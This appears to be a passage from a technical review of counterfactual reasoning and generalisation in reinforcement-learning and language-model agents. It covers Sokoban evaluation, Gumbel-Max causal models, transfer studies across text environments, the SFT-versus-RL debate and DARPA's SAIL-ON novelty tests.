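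Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, prove that whenever the model is correct, counterfactuals averaged over real episodes give the same answer as simulating new episodes. An agent with a perfect model and unlimited computing time therefore gains nothing by replaying past episodes to estimate a policy's average performance. Replay can still help if the model has flaws, if the agent can run only a few simulations, or if the question is about a particular episode.

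### Judging a policy on past episodes

Buesing and colleagues studied a flawed model using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so some mistakes are permanent. Their version has three boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. At each of the 50 steps, every tile has a 90% chance of looking empty whatever is on it, so the agent has to piece the layout together over time.

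An ordinary model estimates how well a policy would do by generating layouts and running the policy on them. The generated layouts were often unsolvable, because whether a puzzle can be solved depends on the whole grid, and the estimates were far off. The counterfactual method took recorded episodes of an agent moving at random, inferred the layout behind each one and ran the policy there. Its estimates were accurate when it used all 50 steps to infer the layout. Reweighting the recorded episodes, a standard method that needs no model, gave errors of more than 80%, because random play was so different from the policies being tested.

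Inferred layouts also helped in training, where agents that practised on them did better than agents that practised on invented ones. But the researchers removed much of the difficulty by giving the model the true rules of the game and training it to infer layouts from examples that included the answers. The test puzzles also came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the experiment shows better learning in familiar conditions.

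Buesing and colleagues warn that wrong inferences can make an agent too optimistic. For instance, if the robot fell because of a faulty motor but attributes the fall to the fast route, it will overestimate how well the slow route would have gone.

Once the layout is known, Sokoban's rules fully determine the result of each move. When chance affects each step, several structural causal models can fit the same data but give different results for individual cases, as with the two tyres. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposes a way to choose among them. In one of its examples, an action can have four outcomes.

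| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. One model that fits all these probabilities implies that the alternative action would have led to outcome 3. This is odd, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the result can switch to another outcome only if the alternative action multiplies that outcome's probability by more than it multiplies the observed outcome's, which here is true only of outcome 4.

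Their Gumbel-Max model satisfies the condition. It gives each outcome a score, log p + g, where p is the outcome's probability and g is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The outcome with the highest score occurs. To compute a counterfactual, the program samples values of g that are consistent with what happened, keeps them fixed and changes the probabilities. In this example, the result would have stayed at outcome 2 about 77% of the time and switched to outcome 4 about 23% of the time. These figures depend on the choice of model, which no amount of data can confirm.

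### New examples from old recordings

Counterfactuals can also provide more training data. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis and colleagues (2020) note that many processes affect each other only occasionally. Two balls on a table, for example, move independently until they collide. If the balls do not touch in either of two recordings, a program can combine the first ball's movement from one with the second ball's movement from the other. The result is a plausible recording of something that never happened, and the program needs no model of how balls move to produce it.

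The program has to check that the parts are independent both before and after the swap, so it rejects a source recording if the part to be copied was interacting with something else, and it rejects a combination if its parts would interact. 100 recordings of three balls give up to a million combinations before these checks. Pitis and colleagues propose using the extra examples to train agents on tasks with this kind of structure.

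*MoCoDA* (2022) extends the idea by using a learned model to predict what happens next in the recombined situations. An agent can train on these predictions for a task that may be new, so the method is aimed more directly at unfamiliar conditions. It can cover new combinations of things the agent has already seen. For example, a robot that has met wet floors and open doors separately could practise with both together, provided the door doesn't affect its grip.

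Many difficult combinations fail the independence check. For instance, low friction and low gravity can't be combined through recombination, because both affect the same movement and their effects can't be copied separately.

### Altered environments

Researchers can use a simulator to change the environment itself. In *Transfer learning with causal counterfactual reasoning in Decision Transformers*, Boustati, Chockler and McNamee (2021) began with an agent that had learned to cross a single grid with six obstacles. They ran it on 2,000 other arrangements of six obstacles and let it explore for ten steps whenever it got stuck. They then used recordings of these runs to train a new agent, a Decision Transformer, which is a network that learns to predict actions from past sequences of states, actions and rewards.

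They tested it on 1,000 unseen arrangements of six obstacles, and on others with seven. The original agent reached the goal in fewer than 30% of the six-obstacle grids, as did a Decision Transformer trained only on recordings from the original grid. Training on the altered grids helped, and it helped more when the researchers gave extra weight to recordings from grids where the original agent had done well. The best version cut the average episode length from 212 steps to 135 with six obstacles and from 170 to 124 with seven.

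This tests the agent in unfamiliar conditions, since no training grid had seven obstacles. It is less clear what the result shows about counterfactual reasoning, because the method draws new arrangements at random, as domain randomisation does, rather than inferring chance events from past episodes. Boustati and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained directly on the 2,000 altered grids, so the benefit may come entirely from the variety. They also acknowledge that the method needs an accurate simulator, which is unrealistic for most problems.

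### Records of only one way of acting

An agent without a simulator can learn a world model from records, but the model may be wrong about actions that nobody took. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a controller that pushes a ball toward a height of 62.5. When the ball is at height y, the push is about a = (62.5 − y)/15, and the next height is y + a on average.

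The controller pushes hard only when the ball is far below the line, so in the records the largest pushes come before the lowest positions. Since the height y is about 62.5 − 15a in every record, where a is the force of the push, the formula 62.5 − 14a predicts the next height almost as well as the correct formula, y + a. At a height of 47.5 the controller pushes with a force of 1, and both formulas correctly predict 48.5. With a push of 2 from the same height, the ball would rise to 49.5, but the wrong formula predicts 34.5. Models trained in the usual way made this kind of mistake, predicting that a harder push would lower the ball.

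Chen and colleagues estimate which behaviour the model would predict worst, and give more weight to the records most relevant to it. The resulting models were much more accurate for controllers that had not produced the records. The laws of motion stayed the same throughout, so the experiments tested the models on unfamiliar behaviour but not in an unfamiliar environment.

Another remedy is to vary the agents' actions while recording them. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* describes 1,240 world models trained on recordings of simulated agents that sometimes acted at random instead of following their usual policy. The study found no direct benefit from a causal graph under full observation, but more random actions led to better predictions when the agents later followed hostile policies very unlike those in the recordings. In one navigation task, the error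 fell by up to a factor of 100.

Models with more accurate graphs also predicted better, but this link disappeared among models trained with the same share of random actions. Random actions improved both the graphs and the predictions, so the link alone doesn't show that accurate graphs improve prediction. Using a deliberately corrupted graph gave worse results than using no graph, and too many random actions harmed transfer to new layouts.

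This comparison tests knowledge of interventions, not counterfactuals, but it suggests a control that counterfactual studies need. A method that generates alternatives usually also gives the agent more varied data, so researchers have to hold the variety constant to find out whether the reasoning itself helped.

### Telling an action from luck

In a recent set of experiments, agents use counterfactuals to learn from fewer attempts. Suppose action B earns 1 point more than action A on average, but luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability on each attempt. If an agent tries each action once, B earns 1 point more half the time, 21 more a quarter of the time and 19 less a quarter of the time. If the luck were the same for both actions, B would always earn exactly 1 point more.

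Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, build this comparison into training. Their method starts from a standard algorithm, RLOO, which makes several attempts from the same state and judges each one against the others. With m attempts, the policy changes in the direction

(1/m) Σ (Gⱼ − bⱼ) zⱼ.

Gⱼ is the return from attempt j, bⱼ is the average return from the other attempts, and zⱼ is the change that would make the action in attempt j more likely. In RLOO, each attempt has its own chance events. Kim and colleagues keep one real attempt and replace the rest with counterfactual versions of it, in which the agent may act differently but the chance events stay the same.

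They prove that the direction is still correct on average with any structural causal model that fits the environment's probabilities, provided the counterfactuals are exact. The choice of model matters for Oberst and Sontag because they want answers about individual cases, but here it affects only how much the estimate varies from one attempt to the next.

The estimate is guaranteed to vary less if luck's own effect on the outcome is large enough relative to how much luck changes the effect of the action. With both measured as standard deviations, the ratio must be at least 1 + √(m + 4), where m is the number of attempts, or about 3.8 for four attempts. For the robot with two routes, the ratio is never above 1 because luck affects only the fast route. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this case, although the method might still help.

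A counterfactual world model can also be easier to learn than an ordinary one. In a game where obstacles appear at random, an ordinary model has to predict the next obstacle. A counterfactual model is given the obstacle from the real attempt and only has to predict what would change if the agent jumped. Kim and colleagues prove that a counterfactual model can learn more accurately from the same amount of data when the chance events can take many values or affect the outcome much more than the action does. The proofs apply to chance events that can be inferred from what happened afterwards, such as the position of an obstacle.

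Results on two simple tasks supported the theory. In one, an agent saw a number and had to choose the same number, but noise shifted its choice before scoring. In the other, many agents did this at once and shared a single reward, so the other agents' errors added to the randomness in each agent's reward. Ordinary methods did worse as the noise or the number of agents grew, while the counterfactual models remained easy to learn and led to better policies.

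Both tasks gave the models pairs of outcomes with the same luck, which are rarely available outside a simulator. Kim and colleagues did without such pairs for the Chrome browser's dinosaur game by training a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image of the next moment of the game. They ran the model backwards to recover the noise behind an image the agent had seen, then forwards from that noise with a different action to produce the counterfactual image. The counterfactual images had about a quarter of the error in the obstacles that ordinary predictions had. The table shows averages over 15 training runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

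| Attempts used in training | Obstacles hit (%) | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, in the real game | 7.3 ± 14.2 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Counterfactual, in the real game | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Independent, in a learned model | 7.9 ± 14.1 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Counterfactual, in a learned model | 3.8 ± 1.2 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The large spreads suggest that a few runs with independent attempts went badly wrong, so the main benefit may be reliability. With 15 runs, the differences in the averages could be due to chance.

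All these tests used the same conditions as training. The theory also assumes that the chance events at each step are independent of those at earlier steps. A hidden condition that persists, such as a floor that stays wet for the whole trip, breaks this assumption. Kim and colleagues leave such conditions to future work, although lasting hidden changes are among those an agent most needs to handle after deployment.

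### Language-model agents that retry a decision

A language-model agent working in software can sometimes go back to an earlier step and try a different action to find out what would have happened. Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this in *Counterfactual Distillation*. After a failure, or at regular intervals, the agent reviews its work, picks a step where it went wrong and writes a short lesson. The program resets the environment and repeats the original actions up to that step. The agent then makes a new decision with the lesson in view and continues from there.

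The model then learns to make the new decision from the original history, without the lesson. In a shopping task, for example, an agent might buy a shirt in the wrong size, note that it should check the size first, and return to the product page to do so. Training makes it more likely to check without the note. The model also trains on its successful attempts so that it doesn't lose skills it already has.

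Ge and colleagues applied the method to older open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, that had already been trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm that rewarded only final success. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5 solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 128 attempts. The competitive programming results are for the version with 72 billion parameters, and the rest are for the version with 7 billion.

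| Task | GRPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 128 attempts | With retried decisions, 1 attempt | With retried decisions, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 67.5 | 85.4 | 66.5 | 89.2 |
| Household chores in text | 69.5 | 91.4 | 67.5 | 94.3 |
| Science experiments in text | 27.2 | 57.3 | 27.9 | 62.0 |
| Sokoban | 58.2 | 68.0 | 64.6 | 78.4 |
| Competitive programming | 20.5 | 37.0 | 17.1 | 47.9 |

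Except in Sokoban, the benefit appears mainly when the models get many attempts. They seem to have learned a wider range of strategies without becoming much better at choosing the right one first. This could help an agent that can check its answers and try again, but not one that has only one attempt.

Part of the improvement may come from additional training. With more GRPO steps, the same model solved 70.7% of Sokoban puzzles in one attempt, up from 64.6% in the table. But alternating GRPO with retried decisions raised this to 78.7%. In the science tasks, Ge and colleagues also compared practice on successful attempts alone with the full method. Adding the revised decisions raised success over 128 attempts from 59.3% to 62.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 67.3% to 72.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model. These comparisons are better evidence than the table that the revised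 decisions themselves help.

After training on competitive programming, the models attempted MBPP, a set of short Python exercises not used in that training. One Llama model scored 4.2 percentage points lower after GRPO than before any task-specific training, while the version trained on revised decisions scored higher than the original. The shift is modest because the new problems still involved writing code, but the result suggests that training on revised decisions damages skills outside the training tasks less than GRPO does.

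Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs informative feedback and an environment that can return to an earlier state. A puzzle that the agent can reload meets the second requirement, but a task with irreversible actions, such as sending an email, does not.

In *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply counterfactual reasoning while the agent is planning. Their system represents planning as a structural causal model and estimates which features of the environment matter for the current task. It then makes counterfactual changes to the planned actions and uses the predicted effects to improve the plan. They report better generalisation and adaptation in an open-world environment. As with the altered grids, measuring how much of the improvement comes from the counterfactual step would require a comparison with an agent that had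 equally varied experience without that step.

### A variable the model lacks

The main objection to Samarasinghe's proposal is that a model can only vary what it represents. If the robot's model has no variable for wetness, the robot can ask what would have happened on the slow route or with better luck, but not what would have happened on a dry floor. The changes that designers failed to anticipate are the ones most likely to be missing. The tests above do little to answer this objection, because the researchers knew what would vary. (One agent in the blind tests discussed later did use counterfactual reasoning, in a version of Minecraft called Polycraft.)

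Oberst and Sontag show how badly a missing variable can mislead. They simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using four vital signs and three possible treatments. They recorded 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy, then hid blood glucose and diabetes from the program learning from the records. By two standard estimates, the learned policy was better than the recorded one, but it was actually worse. The counterfactual estimate was about as wrong as the other two.

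But the counterfactuals also pointed to the error. According to the model, 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. A doctor could check each of these claims against the patient's chart. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Because dangerous swings in glucose are fairly rare, the program had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops and their other three vital signs are normal.

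This is the best reply to the objection. A counterfactual turns a general flaw in a model into a claim about a particular case, and someone with information the model lacks may see that the claim is wrong. Developers of self-driving cars use simulated "what if" drives in a similar way. The reply supports using counterfactuals to help people inspect agents, which is close to Samarasinghe's third use, explanation. It gives less support for their use by an agent that has to cope alone.

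After a few trips, such an agent can notice that its model is missing something, because it slips far more often than expected. But it only needs to count slips to learn this, and replaying the trips won't tell it that the floor is wet. To learn that, it needs new information, such as a test of the floor, and a way to add wetness to its model.

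## Transfer studies of language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far learned only from one family of simulators or one kind of recording. A language-model agent is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. By its first task, it has already been trained on descriptions of wet floors, forklifts and broken warning lamps.

The breadth of pretraining data makes it hard to establish that any task lies outside a language model's training distribution. Developers rarely publish the training documents, and even a full list would not show which passages resemble a new task closely enough to help. For example, WebShop, a simulated online shop used in both of the main studies below, was released in 2022. The models in those studies date from 2024, so their pretraining data may well have included descriptions of WebShop and sample solutions.

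Later training is much narrower. Developers typically have the model imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then apply reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs environments where an agent can attempt a task many times and receive a score. These are expensive to build, so they cover only a small part of what people will ask the agent to do. Transfer studies apply reinforcement learning in some environments and measure success in others, though these may be new only to the reinforcement learning stage.

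### Practice in one environment, tests in three others

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, used four text-only environments. The agent does household chores in ALFWorld, buys a product that fits a description in WebShop, pushes a box to a target in Sokoban, and carries out laboratory experiments in SciWorld.

Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model at first solved almost nothing in WebShop or SciWorld, so they gave two versions preliminary training. One practised briefly in WebShop. The other learned to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of each version for 150 steps of reinforcement learning, each copy in a single environment. The table shows the second version's success rates before this reinforcement learning and the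 change in percentage points after it.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

All 12 changes in the other environments were losses. The first version did even worse in some cases. Training it in ALFWorld cut its success rate in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%, although its Sokoban score rose slightly.

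Many of these losses are a kind of forgetting, because the agents had already practised in most of the test environments during their head start. Only Sokoban was new to both versions. Imitation seems to have reduced losses in the environments it covered but increased them in Sokoban, which it left out. After training in Sokoban, WebShop success fell by 19 points for the first version and 4 points for the second. After training in WebShop, Sokoban success stayed level for the first version but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for the second.

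### Longer states and longer plans

Liu and colleagues identified two properties of the training environment that were associated with smaller losses. The first is how much information a state contains, which they measured by its average length in characters. The second is how much planning a task needs, which they measured by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. The last column averages the losses in the table above.

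| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

The evidence for this pattern is weak because it comes from only four environments. ALFWorld is the only one with short states and WebShop is the only one with short attempts, so each property mostly just identifies one environment, and many other differences between the four would fit the results equally well. Realism fits less well. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld more than it resembles Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, yet agents trained in Sokoban solved 13% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 10% for agents trained in ALFWorld.

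Another possible explanation is that agents forget more when they learn more. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained for longer in the two environments with the smallest losses. The average loss after SciWorld training rose from 2.2 to 4.0 points. After Sokoban training it rose from 3.7 to 4.7, the same as after WebShop training, but by then the agents had gained 68 points in Sokoban, more than twice the gain in WebShop. So the amount learned matters, but for each point gained, agents forget less after training in some environments than in others.

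They also tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to the states in half of the training attempts, while keeping tasks and rewards the same. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that the wall is blue or that a monitor shows a shopping page. The method is close to domain randomisation, and it raised success in 11 of 15 tests in other environments. The largest gain for the second version came after WebShop training, when success in ALFWorld rose from 17.0% to 25.8%.

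That was also the only one of the 15 results in which the agent did better than before reinforcement learning. In the other 14, the added text at best reduced the loss in performance. The experiment is better evidence than the correlation because only the text changed. But the added text may have worked by teaching the agents to ignore distractions, in which case an environment with long states full of useful information might not have the same effect.

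Reasoning in words before each action had a larger effect in some tests. After ALFWorld training, the second version solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks with this reasoning and 1.0% when Liu and colleagues switched it off for both training and testing. Switching it off usually hurt transfer, though it helped in a few tests. In the training environment, removing the reasoning sometimes made no difference or improved results, so a developer who tested only there could conclude that it was unnecessary.

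### Small gains elsewhere, and mismatched interfaces

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and five environments. These were ALFWorld and WebShop again, plus SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items by Minecraft recipes) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world).

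Within an environment, training transferred well between easy and hard tasks. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. Transfer to other environments was much weaker (see the table of changes for the larger model).

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
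|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Transfer was best from SearchQA to WebShop, which makes sense because both involve searching. The untrained model pasted the whole instruction into WebShop's search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

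Xi and colleagues attribute several failures to the interface, meaning what the agent reads and which actions it may take. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think agents trained there came to depend on the list. That would explain why their performance collapsed in WebShop, which provides no such list. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." after every invalid action, so an agent with the wrong habits gets no hint about how to correct them.

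The explanation for BabyAI is plausible but incomplete. The smaller model had trained with the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Its ALFWorld score fell instead, from 13.2 to 4.5.

Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mixture. However, further training could also hurt transfer. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

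In both studies, agents gained far more in the environment where they trained than they gained or lost elsewhere. The studies differ on whether training helped or hurt performance elsewhere, even for the same pair of environments. ALFWorld training lowered WebShop success for both of Liu and colleagues' versions and raised it for both of Xi and colleagues' Qwen models. The agents' starting points probably explain some of this difference. Liu and colleagues' agents had practised in WebShop and could forget what they had learned, whereas the Qwen models had no such practice and could benefit simply from learning to act over many turns. The base models and scoring also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

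### Does imitation memorise?

These results seem to conflict with the well-known claim in the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation.) The researchers first fine-tuned a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, then continued with either more imitation or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for each.

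In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model had to find its way through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Further tests changed only the appearance, from black suits to red or from New York to other cities. The table gives percentage scores in the changed conditions. For the new direction words, the score is the share of correct steps.

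| Change | Input | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | Text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values | Images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words | Text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words | Images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of suits | Images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | Images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

In Chu and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning helped every time and imitation hurt every time. But these tests changed one rule or the look of a single task, and the prompt stated the new rule. The most similar test in Xi and colleagues' study is the switch between easy and hard tasks, where reinforcement learning also transferred well. Moving from household chores to online shopping is a much larger change. Neither of the later studies compared reinforcement learning with imitation on equal terms, so they don't contradict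 Chu and colleagues' results. They do show that "RL generalizes" describes those results too broadly.

The main dispute is about imitation. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave imitation too little data. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced eight answers per question, while imitation usually gets one. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning, where reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

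Imitation transferred less well than reinforcement learning when it used one correct answer per question. It nearly caught up when it used about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had found. It matched reinforcement learning when Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 wrong answers, which may still contain useful steps. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the answers came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Larger sets of answers included more of the rarer solution methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often on the new problems.

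This suggests that imitation can do more than memorise, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The result doesn't make reinforcement learning redundant, because the best imitation data came mostly from a model already trained with it. Hou and colleagues' problems also require a single answer, so the result may not extend to agents that act over many steps.

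Some of the measured failures may come from the form of the answers more than from poor reasoning. The imitation-trained model scored 1.3% with the new direction words, probably less than random guessing among the permitted moves would score, so it had most likely kept giving compass directions. Similarly, one of Hou and colleagues' imitation models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question, where guessing would earn about 10%. A model can produce the right answer and still fail if the scoring program doesn't accept the answer's form. This is still a failure when an agent is in use, but it is much easier to fix than a lack of understanding.

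*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons measure only whether training damages a model's existing abilities, not whether the model gains new ones. Liu and colleagues also mostly measured such damage. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports that imitation followed by reinforcement learning helps mainly when the starting model is weak and can harm a strong one. In Chu and colleagues' card game, reinforcement learning failed completely without prior imitation because the model rambled instead of answering.

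### Easy questions and a humanoid robot

The best current models are far stronger than any of these, and two measurements from November 2026 give some idea of how they handle variation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

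The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower when all its answers had to be right than when at least one did.

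The drop for the top models doesn't show that variants confuse them, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose difficult questions, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed on it. Still, pretraining must have included a great deal about counting and colours, so these are errors on familiar material. Of these errors, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text.

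Unlike the exam, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) involves acting, through a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a general-purpose language model practised in five scenes and could write notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, which differed in room, layout, lighting and details such as the melody to play. Each attempt started from a fresh copy of the notes and code, so they had to contain anything the model had learned in practice.

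GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and in 31 of 70 attempts at the other tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing the packages. But in 90 attempts, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

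The pattern suggests that the models' main difficulty was handling plates and cloth, rather than adjusting to a new room or melody, because similar changes did not worsen walking and only slightly worsened piano playing. In older tests, Anthropic found that success depended heavily on how a model was connected to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. As in the text environments, a poor score may therefore reflect the interface as much as the model.

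### From small models to frontier systems

Drawing conclusions about frontier systems from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters is risky. In Xi and colleagues' results, the average gain in other environments was almost the same for both model sizes, 3.3 and 3.4 points. But in 6 of the 20 pairs of environments, such as BabyAI and WebShop, training helped one model and hurt the other. If roughly doubling a model's size can reverse an effect, researchers cannot reliably predict that effect in a frontier model.

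Frontier systems may well do better. They normally reason before acting, which preserved transfer in most of Liu and colleagues' tests, and their developers can afford many more training environments. They also improve quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, compared with 25% three months earlier, and general-purpose language models hold the top two places in the ranking.

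However, some of the gains in small models probably came from learning basics, such as how to phrase a search or issue a valid action. A frontier model already has those skills, so narrow training could help it less elsewhere while still causing losses. To test this, the developer would have to train copies of a frontier model with and without particular environments, as Liu and colleagues did with Llama.

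Researchers outside the company that developed a model have to study the finished model without knowing which environments it was trained in. They can at least create the test after the model is trained, as with the games in ARC-AGI-3, so that the model cannot have been trained on it.

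## Blind tests: changes hidden from the agents' designers

Even if a test doesn't exist until after training, the agent's designers may know roughly what it will contain. If they expect gravity to change, for example, they can make gravity an adjustable number in the agent's world model and leave everything else fixed. The agent will then adapt quickly to different gravity but may still fail when something else changes.

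To prevent this, DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, hid the changes from the designers. Holder and colleagues report that it selected ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them. The evaluators wrote programs that generated changes in Angry Birds, Minecraft, Monopoly, the shooting game ViZDoom and CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They also tested image and activity recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle eight kinds of change in three domains plus a separate military domain, which made it harder to tailor an agent to a single game.

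| Kind of change | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of the agent's own |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
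| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

In the final phase, the agents also had to report which kind of change they had met, so their designers knew the possible kinds in advance. The designers could prepare for a change in how pieces interact, for example, but did not know which interaction would change. The programme tested the agents on these changes in games they had already learned.

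### One trial and two measures

In a trial, the agent plays a series of games, starting with the ordinary version. The evaluators then introduce a change without telling the agent when. They repeat the trial with the change at different points, and they also run a baseline agent that cannot adapt.

The agent also has to report when it thinks something has changed. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent reports a change after it happens and not before. This standard is strict because an agent that raises a false alarm in 2% of ordinary games has a 26% chance of raising at least one in 15 such games.

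Two measures describe how well the agent copes:

reaction performance = agent's score after the change / baseline's score before it

relative improvement = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after).

Suppose the baseline wins 0.8 of its games before the change and 0.3 after it, and the agent wins 0.6 after it. The reaction performance is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the agent wins three quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. The relative improvement is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67, where 0.5 would mean that the agent did no better than the baseline after the change.

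Either measure can be misleading on its own. If the baseline had also won 60% of its games after the change, the reaction performance would still be 0.75, even though adapting had brought no advantage. An agent that wins 2% of its games while the baseline wins 1% has a relative improvement of 0.67, even though both have practically failed. The evaluators also calculated both measures for the first 10% of games after the change, and relative improvement for the last 10%, to see whether an agent coped at once or recovered later.

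### An agent that experiments in Polycraft

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, describes an agent for Polycraft, a version of Minecraft. The agent has to make a pogo stick, which involves mining, trading and collecting rubber from trees while a rival competes for the same materials.

The agent plans with explicit rules. Each rule lists an action's preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its expected effects. The agent treats a mismatch between expected and observed effects as a sign of novelty.

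If an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent corrects the rule and makes a new plan. If the action does nothing, the agent may repeat it, try it under a new condition (such as holding a tool while cutting a tree), or try other actions on the same object. One version can also use reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching a state from which the planner can complete the task.

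This last resort produced unexpected solutions. In one test, the evaluators added birch trees that gave no rubber, and the basic agent failed whenever its planner chose a birch. The learning version cut down all the birches, so its planner could choose only oaks.

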